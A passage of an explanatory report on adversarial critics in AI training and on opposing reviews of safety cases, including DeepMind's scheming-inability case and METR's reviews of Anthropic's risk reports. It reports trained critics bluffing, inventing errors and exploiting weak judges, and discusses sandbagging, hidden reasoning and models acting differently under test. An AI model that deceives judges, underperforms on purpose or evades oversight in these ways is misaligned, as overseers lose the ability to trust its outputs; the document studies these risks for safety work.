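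Without a critic, the solver's reward generally kept rising while the judge's reliability fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. Late in training, almost every solution contained remarks that served to sway the judge, and the judge's written assessments had shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| How the solver trained | Peak accuracy on new questions |
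|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key (2.1 ÷ 4.7). The gain is only about two percentage points, and the comparison uses three training runs without a critic, four with one, and only one with the answer key. Staying near peak accuracy is probably more valuable than this gain, because on a task with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

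### Rewards that override instructions

Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker", who confirms correct solutions and objects only to errors that change the answer. They told others to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that it was right. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end both groups behaved the same way and rarely conceded.

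The trained critics mostly raised two kinds of objection. One kind was about steps the solver had actually skipped or claims it hadn't justified, and the judge found these objections convincing. The other was about the wording of the question, such as whether it allowed complex numbers. These objections occasionally won the critic a few votes but seldom a majority.

The critic stopped being honest because the game rewarded it for objecting even to right solutions. Suppose a right solution gets 95% of the votes if the critic concedes and 85% if the critic quibbles about wording. Quibbling triples the critic's reward, from 0.05 to 0.15. The game has no penalty for a false objection, so even a slight chance of winning votes makes one worth raising.

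Training doesn't always remove a bad instruction. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, but it soon stopped because right answers won more votes. They also told a critic to mislead a weakened judge. This critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge kept accepting them, which earned the critic votes.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with the answer key. A critic rewarded for giving the right verdict learned to do so fairly well, but one rewarded for persuading the judge of it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or kept to its initial judgment.

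### Bluffs, rebuttals and word limits

The critics behaved much worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They then relied mostly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from the solution or false claims that the solver had misread the question. Their valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes.

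Letting the solver reply to the critique made the weakened judge more reliable and more attentive to the mathematics. The solver's accuracy rose nearly to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply did not help in early tests, because that judge was already reliable. The replies were unpleasant in tone, with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

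A reply to a critic's objections may not help every judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that untrained debaters helped only judges above a certain level of ability.

In early runs with no word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every question, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The researchers then tried penalising critiques that exceeded limits of 50, 100 or 150 words. These limits kept the game balanced, although critics allowed 150 words were more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, critics trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge.

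Word limits also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. In a safety review, 100 words may be enough to point out that the tests left out network commands, but too few to explain how three permissions that look harmless are dangerous together. The company could give the manager a 100-word version and the engineer a version as long as the critic needs.

### How can poor critiques produce a better solver?

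The solver can learn from a judge that is sometimes wrong, as long as right solutions get higher rewards than wrong ones on average. A critic that objects to everything can still increase that difference.

Suppose 80 of a solver's 100 solutions are right. Without a critic, the judge accepts 90% of the right solutions and 70% of the wrong ones. When a critic argues against all 100, the judge accepts only 60% of the right solutions and 20% of the wrong ones.

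| | No critic | Critic attacks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 70% | 20% |
| Solver's advantage from being right | 20 points | 40 points |
| Judge's verdicts that are correct | 78% | 64% |
| Critic's precision | n/a | 20% at best |

The judge makes more mistakes than before, and at least four in five of the critic's attacks are wrong, but the solver now gains twice as much from a right answer. This gain would not have grown if the critic's wrong attacks had worked equally well against right and wrong solutions.

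Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar combination in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. The solver became more accurate even though the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. Wells and colleagues used less capable models and easier questions, most of which their starting model could already answer. These differences make it hard to tell why their judge fared worse.

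These results are more encouraging for someone training a solver than for someone who wants a list of flaws. A company reviewing a safety case is in the second group because it will read the critic's objections and may have to check each one. Kenton and colleagues describe what their critics wrote but didn't count how many objections were correct.

### Does the critic need to learn?

Training models to debate can make a judge more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to defend assigned answers about stories that the judge couldn't read. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

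Arnesen and colleagues also had two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, then showed the judge both arguments side by side. This removed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's benefit may come from the judge reading both sides, even when neither side rebuts the other.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould et al., Arcadia Alignment, 2026) separated the effect of having a critic from the effect of improving it. For each of 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The critic's instructions forbade it to concede. The researchers then simulated training, without training any models, by favouring the solutions that the judge found most convincing and the critiques that did the most damage.

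On the programming questions, favouring the solutions that a judge rated highest without a critic's help lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference to average accuracy on any of the three tasks. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs.

This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who found in early tests that using a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver was no better than using none. A solver in a long training run has time to learn what an unchanging critic misses, while Arcadia Alignment's method picks from solutions the model has already written. Arcadia Alignment's researchers say more pressure on the solver might reveal a benefit from improving the critic.

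The averages also hide differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critiques helped because they included a specific case in which the program failed. One of these programs was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps a walker takes to visit every point on a map. The simplest map that exposes the error has a centre, where the walker starts, and two points joined to it. The program's formula gives 6 steps. A weak critique worked through this map, also got 6, and said the formula matched by accident. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique got 4 and called the formula wrong. With that critique, the judge's estimate was 0%.

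The right answer is 5. The walker reaches one point on the first step, returns on the second, and then needs 3 more steps on average to reach the other. The stronger critique found a real flaw but supported it with a wrong calculation. Checking the claim itself is better, because an engineer who checked only the critic's arithmetic might have dismissed the objection.

On another question, the program was wrong, but even the best critic couldn't find a case where it failed. The critic listed several supposed flaws, tried an example, and wrote that the program handled it correctly. Choosing more persuasive critiques lowered accuracy on this question. When a critic can't find a real failure, rewarding persuasiveness may only select for better-sounding guesses.

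### Flaws that nobody can locate

A critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, after testing debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with very few false steps, without either debater knowing where they were. The honest debater could only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere.

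For example, a calculation can show that 91 isn't prime without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 64. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 91 is prime because no number from 2 to 5 divides it and no number from 6 to 9 does. (Any larger divisor would have to be paired with one below 10.) The opponent can expose the lie by trying all eight numbers and finding that 7 divides 91.

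A computer can still run a quick test of this kind on a 600-digit number, but there is no publicly known fast way to find the number's divisors. The opponent knows that one half of the range contains a divisor but can't tell which. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen half again, and the debate almost certainly ends at a short range that contains no divisor, so the judge checks it and finds nothing wrong.

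Barnes and Christiano doubt that this exact example would fool a judge for long, because a judge could learn that finding divisors is much harder than testing for primes. Their physics debates were harder to judge. Honest arguments could also be long, and a dishonest opponent could object that they must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether a long argument was honest or dishonest, the judge saw that nearly every step anyone checked was right.

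The coding company could face this problem if it claims that none of 10,000 pieces of code contains a security hole. A critic may know from a recent break-in that at least one piece does, but not which one. The break-in is already a good rebutting defeater, so an ordinary review should accept the objection. If a debate required the critic to name the faulty piece, it would probably favour the company.

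### What the newer protocols prove

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the critic can express doubt without locating the flaw. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and show that it is too high or too low.

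Suppose the prover gives ten smaller claims that must all be true for the argument to hold, but one is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. It can also say the whole argument is false, because exactly one claim is wrong. The prover probably picks a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so it gains little. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point.

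Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can answer all its smaller claims and its argument is stable. They call an argument stable if, when each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. They also prove that an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover on average, using a comparable amount of computation, even if the prover's argument is unstable.

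The guarantee covers the average question, not every question. Each split must have few parts because the computation grows so quickly with their number. The protocol also rejects some correct arguments because they are too delicate. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

Guan and Hou tested this protocol in *When Debate Fails*, with trained language models on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

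*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. The critic may show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors and win immediately, or pick one part at random to examine more closely. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 research papers support it, and the solver says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the solver must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error (17 ÷ 66). If the solver says only 50 papers support the claim, one error could change the answer, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it.

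When an argument has several levels, the chances at each level multiply. If the chance is one in four at each of three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability, whereas checking every part at the lowest level would take 99³, or about 970,000, checks.

Li and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds for every question and that honesty is each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, consulting it without looking inside, can in general use substantially fewer human judgments. Their result assumes that everyone agrees on how the parts support the conclusion, that an honest solver can answer every part, and that the human judge is right about the smallest parts.

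Many safety cases are the kind of argument that these protocols handle worst. If a top claim depends on 100 supporting claims all being true, one hidden error can defeat it, and checking one claim at random has only a 1% chance of finding that error. Even if all 100 claims are true, the critic could win by showing that the case is too fragile. If the company adds safeguards so that the system stays safe when any one claim fails, the top claim is false only if at least two supporting claims are wrong, which at least doubles the chance that a random check finds an error.

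## What has deliberate opposition found in real safety arguments?

Researchers can check an AI critic's objection to a program by running the program. Objections to safety cases for aircraft and AI models are seldom so easy to check, but critics have examined a few real cases and published their objections. Some of these critics set out to show that the system was unsafe, while others were free to approve it, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches.

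### An aircraft that everyone thought was safe

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when leaking fuel touched a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the British government. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that the people who wrote and approved the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for over thirty years. They treated the case as paperwork, left many hazards unresolved, and misjudged the one that destroyed the aircraft. An outside firm, QinetiQ, was supposed to give independent advice, but Haddon-Cave found that it had not properly checked BAE's work.

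Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advises reviewers to try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who want to show that it is safe tend to collect evidence for that conclusion. If an aircraft's safety argument lacks an analysis of a fuel leak, a reviewer who assumes the aircraft is safe sees incomplete paperwork, while one who suspects it could burn has a reason to inspect the fuel pipe.

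Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to make their writers think about what could go wrong. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) uses the name for a separate document, in which critics would argue that an AI system's dangers are unacceptable. A regulator would weigh it against the developer's safety case, much as a court hears two parties.

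*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning, including "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company. These challengers would only need to show that a claim lacks support.

### Gaining confidence by removing doubts

Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 2010s, makes the search for objections part of writing a safety case. The writers list the reasons why a claim might be false, then look for evidence that rules out each one. Their confidence grows as they remove doubts. If they have removed eight of the ten doubts they listed, they record their confidence as 8|10.

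The coding company claims that its monitor blocks every dangerous command. The team might list four doubts: the monitor may miss commands sent over a network, miss disguised commands, fail under heavy load, or stop working after an update. The 300 successful tests may not remove any of these doubts. If they don't, another 300 tests of the same kind wouldn't help, but testing a few dozen well-chosen network commands might remove the first.

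The method's weakness is that its score depends on who writes the list. A team with little imagination could list four doubts, remove them all and report 4|4. A determined critic who adds six more would lower the score to 4|10, even though the monitor hasn't changed. A team could also pad the list with trivial doubts that are easy to remove. The method therefore needs someone who wants a long list and someone else who refuses to count trivial doubts.

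Doubt about one component can substantially lower confidence in a whole safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* worked through part of a case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the overall claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If a critic's objection cut confidence in one of them to 80%, overall confidence would fall to about 77%. A case with several separate arguments for the same claim would be less fragile.

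Developers can't investigate every doubt at once, so the same paper suggests ranking doubts by how much they would lower confidence, whether they would break the logic of the argument, how likely they are to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve them. A critic who only wants a long list of doubts has no reason to rank them.

### Six reviewers and DeepMind's safety case

The fullest public example of an opposing review is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. It examines an argument Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025 that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend.

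Their argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can use.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of both abilities. Lacking either one would be enough to make it safe.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on this case for three months, which adds up to about four months of one person's work. They say they approached it trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an idea they credit to Leveson. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Then they checked its scope and logic, drew up a model of the whole system, imagined ways it could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, each arguing that DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion.

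**The tests don't adequately support the conclusion.** Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked much the same thing, which was whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. The model might also have done badly on purpose (sandbagging), a possibility DeepMind's researchers had acknowledged but hadn't ruled out.

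**Human oversight may not work as assumed.** The argument relied on people overseeing the model at least as well as they oversee employees, but included no explanation of who would do this or how. AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than anyone has time to review. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

**Testing the product isn't enough.** Aviation and other safety-critical industries also examine how a company controls changes, verifies its test equipment, trains its staff and makes decisions. DeepMind's case covered none of this, although a model could pass every test and then change in an update.

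The objection about repeated tests is the easiest to check, since anyone can read the 11 tasks and count the repeats. The sandbagging objection is harder to settle. If a critic can dismiss every low score by saying the model may have been pretending, no ordinary test can show that a model lacks an ability. The objection becomes useful when it leads to a specific check, such as training the model to do as well as it can and testing it again.

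Whether the objection about product testing is fair depends on what the case was for. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. A research paper can fairly leave out staff training, but a company that released a model based on this paper alone would have a serious gap.

The reviewers praised the case's clarity and the decision to publish the tests. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

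### Does the CrowdStrike outage defeat the claim?

One objection specific enough to trace in full concerns an argument by DeepMind's researchers that a dangerous model would have to be extremely stealthy. They gave this reason: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." If ordinary oversight stops nearly everyone, a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to get past it.

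DeepMind labelled the evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples" in its diagram. The reviewers looked for these and found only a short paragraph saying that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company.

The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. Someone made a mistake in a system with access to millions of machines, and the usual checks missed it without anyone having to hide it.

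Whether this counts as severe harm depends on the definition. DeepMind's case didn't give one, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The CrowdStrike incident meets this threshold. Their other main example, a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital over $460 million, does not. In another paper, DeepMind's researchers described severe harm as something that would "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold open. They could reasonably say that neither incident fits that description.

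DeepMind could also reply that a saboteur needs stealth to keep making harmful changes, whereas an accident needs none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each harmful change a saboteur makes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and a 1 in 100 chance of being recognised as sabotage, after which the saboteur loses access. The saboteur then has about a 9% chance of causing a disaster before getting caught (0.001 ÷ 0.011). If better disguise cuts the chance of recognition to 1 in 10,000, the chance of a disaster rises to about 91%. So stealth can matter even though a careless employee might cause the same disaster by accident.

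This reply works only for a narrow version of the claim. The case's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", and it did not mention scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately chosen this broad wording because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. CrowdStrike is a counterexample to that assumption, at least by the reviewers' definition of severe harm.

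The reviewers mention a better example for the narrow version, but only briefly. In 2008, the bank Société Générale announced that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had lost it about €4.9 billion on bets he had concealed with fake trades. His actions were deliberate and covert, and they got past the bank's controls. DeepMind could still argue that Kerviel was unusually good at evading oversight, since he had previously worked in the part of the bank that processed trades. The dispute would then be about how much stealth he needed, which is closer to what DeepMind's argument depends on.

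The CrowdStrike objection is therefore valid, because the claim is too broad as written and DeepMind's researchers would have to narrow it or support it better. But the objection doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm. If scheming requires situational awareness and the model lacks it, that part of the argument still stands.

DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no reply to the individual objections, and the reviewers describe their work as only a first response in what could be a longer exchange.

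### Which findings needed an opponent?

The reviewers used several methods, so it's possible to see roughly where each finding came from.

| Finding | What the reviewers were doing |
|---|---|
| The main claim covers more than the argument does | Comparing the claim with the rest of the text |
| Most awareness tests check the same skill | Weighing each test as evidence |
| The cited papers don't establish how much awareness a dangerous model needs | Reading the papers |
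| Ordinary mistakes have caused enormous losses | Looking for counterexamples |
| Good test results can't make up for poor management | Writing a counter-case |

A careful reader with no assigned side could have compared the wording, counted the tests and read the cited papers. Looking for counterexamples comes closest to Leveson's advice, because it starts by assuming that a claim may be false. Much of the material in the counter-cases also appeared elsewhere in the review, so writing the counter-cases seems to have helped the reviewers combine separate doubts into a stronger argument more than it helped them find new doubts.

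The review also lists 20 defeaters, which two reviewers produced by going through the argument one element at a time. They mark ten of these as doubts that DeepMind's researchers had already raised. An eleventh, that one pass mark was arbitrary, probably wasn't new, since the reviewers quote DeepMind's description of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". So about half the list came from DeepMind rather than from the reviewers. Those doubts aren't shallow, though, because DeepMind had left them unresolved.

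The reviewers already had many of the other concerns when they compared notes after their first reading. Those with more experience of AI and safety engineering had spotted more of them. At the end of the review, the group found four early doubts that it had never followed up. One was that the case treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be partly able to do it.

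The reviewers put in about 78 working days (6 people × 13 weeks, at one day a week). If all that time went into the list of defeaters, each of the ten not marked as DeepMind's took about eight days. That overstates the time, since the reviewers also wrote counter-cases and recommendations. Still, a company could reasonably begin with several independent readings and then decide whether it needs the other three months.

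These findings don't isolate the effect of the opposing stance, because all six reviewers adopted it. The stance may have made them more suspicious when they read the wording and counted the tests. But they had also just studied how to assess safety cases, which would have helped them whichever side they took.

### Reviewers who were free to agree

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. These reports argue that the risk from particular models is low, though they are not always laid out as safety cases. METR's reviewers could agree, disagree, or accept a conclusion while criticising the argument for it.

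METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took that last course. Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions of their own. METR agreed that the risk was low but doubted that Anthropic's tests could rule out some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic relied partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR thought a model might learn to conceal bad goals almost by instinct, without writing about them, and might recognise a test without saying so.

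METR sorted its objections to Anthropic's report by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue created meaningful uncertainty about some claim, but not enough to affect that conclusion. A critical issue would probably affect it. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review had 9 minor issues, 3 significant ones and no critical ones. The total fell by 11, but METR had also added some new issues between versions, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11.

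This is some of the best evidence available that objections to an AI safety argument were useful, because the developer changed the argument in response. It isn't quite the same as an independent engineer upholding the objections, since an author may change a sentence only because that is easier than arguing.

One correction was clearly factual. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Such training could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's reviewers found this problem by asking a precise question and following it up, which didn't require them to believe, or pretend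 to believe, that the model was dangerous.

They did need access. METR read an unredacted version of the report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique. It also got permission to interview staff privately about Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. DeepMind's outside reviewers had none of this, so they couldn't have discovered a training detail that wasn't in the published paper, however hard they tried.

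Access varied between reviews. For its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with another draft internal critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. As in the earlier review, the argument changed during the process, and METR reviewed both the February version and a revised one. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal report.

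METR was free to agree with Anthropic, but it still challenged the main evidence for one of Anthropic's safety claims. In May 2026, it examined Anthropic's argument that there was little risk of catastrophe from models automating AI research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) concluded that the argument did not adequately support this claim. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR's earlier research had shown that answers to such surveys can be badly calibrated. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

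The November 2026 reviews came from a much deeper investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then.

Part of the disagreement was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's best estimate was only slightly under two, and it thought the true figure might well be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was true of 1.97, but it left out the uncertainty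 readers needed to judge how close the company was to the threshold. Only someone who had seen the private version could have made this objection.

Outsiders can't check objections that depend on private evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing and they didn't change their conclusions. Unlike an appointed attacker, who has a reason to be harsh, a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may have a reason to be gentle.

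The reviews of DeepMind and Anthropic raised a very similar doubt, that a model might behave differently when it knows people are testing it. The opposing reviewers treated this as one of several arguments that could each defeat DeepMind's use of its tests. METR considered it significant but still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, because the model had limited abilities and experience with earlier models was reassuring. In this case, reviewers with and without an opposing stance noticed the same problem and differed mainly in how much weight they gave it. A company deciding whether to release a model would want METR's overall judgment as well as the list of problems.

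### Objections written by language models

Language models can list defeaters much faster than six people. In 2024, Viger and colleagues had a model use eliminative argumentation to generate 171 defeaters for two safety cases. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and the other was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The cases had 317 and 506 elements, so examining them all would take a person a long time.

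In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed how two safety experts rated the defeaters. The experts scored three parts of each defeater: what was wrong, where in the case the problem lay, and why it mattered. A part scored 0 if it was missing or didn't meet the requirements, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

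One defeater concerned the cruise control's "black box" radar and machine-learning system. It scored 1 for naming the problem ("what") because the doubt was vague, 0 for naming the claim it challenged ("where"), and 2 for its reason ("why"), which was that people may not foresee the failures of a system they don't understand. Another defeater concerned the collider safety case's complete reliance on one system to detect lost beam. It scored 2 for the problem, 2 for the claim, and 1 for the reason.

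The experts gave no overall verdict on whether each defeater was useful. Their marks for "why" are probably the closest substitute.

| Marks for "why" | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Defeaters | 75 | 97 |
| Top mark from one expert | 55 (73%) | 65 (67%) |
| Top mark from the other | 50 (67%) | 69 (71%) |
| Same mark from both | 42 (56%) | 61 (63%) |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.024 | 0.147 |

(The two groups add up to 172, one more than the stated total.)

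Each expert thought about 70% of the defeaters were specific and reasonable, but they often picked different ones. The totals imply that both experts gave the top mark to only about half of the defeaters (36 or 37 for cruise control and 49 or 50 for CERN).

Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

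A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the cruise control, the experts agreed on 56% of the marks. If each had given as many 0s, 1s and 2s as they did, but at random, they would have agreed on about 57%. They agreed more about "where", with a kappa of 0.442 for the cruise control and 0.329 for CERN, perhaps because it's easier to see whether a defeater names a claim than to judge whether its reason is good.

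The disagreement makes real flaws hard to count, because the number depends on which expert counts them. The rating scale makes this worse, since experts can rate a defeater highly for being clear and reasonable without checking whether it's right. For example, the collider may have a backup for its beam-loss detectors that the safety case describes elsewhere. If so, the objection would be shallow despite its good ratings.

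Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to predict the experts' marks, using defeaters that the two had agreed on. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84 and matched individual experts more consistently than they matched each other. This could help a company discard vague objections before an engineer sees them. But the software is trained to predict what the experts tend to approve of, so if both approve of a plausible but false objection, the software will probably rate it highly too.

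A language model may also describe a hazard or failure condition instead of a flaw in the argument's reasoning. Graydon (2025), cited by Rohlinger and colleagues, notes that some researchers now use "defeater" for hazards and failure conditions. For example, "the radar may fail in heavy rain" describes a hazard, but it counts against the cruise control's safety case only if the case ignores rain or deals with it badly. Graydon suggests that a general search for defeaters may not replace an ordinary analysis of what could go wrong with the system.

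### Measuring what the reviewers missed

The effect of telling reviewers to oppose DeepMind's safety case is unknown, because no comparison group of six people had the same 78 days to review it without that instruction. Comparing the actual reviewers with METR's doesn't isolate the effect, because the two groups examined different arguments about different models with very different access. If METR had adopted an opposing stance, it might have found more problems in Anthropic's reports, or found the same ones and refused to accept the conclusion.

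The number of flaws that everyone missed is also unknown. The Nimrod fire, which killed 14 people, revealed one fatal flaw in the safety case, but we don't know how many others there were. Nobody had appointed a hostile reviewer, so we also don't know whether one would have caught the flaw in time.

Two teams working separately could estimate how many flaws remain unfound, using a method similar to the one biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws that survive checking, another finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12 flaws, or half. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones.

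The published lists can't be used for this calculation in DeepMind's case. The outside reviewers had read DeepMind's own doubts before writing theirs, so they may have copied the ten that appear on both lists. No neutral engineer has judged all 20, so the precision of the best-documented opposing review is also unknown.
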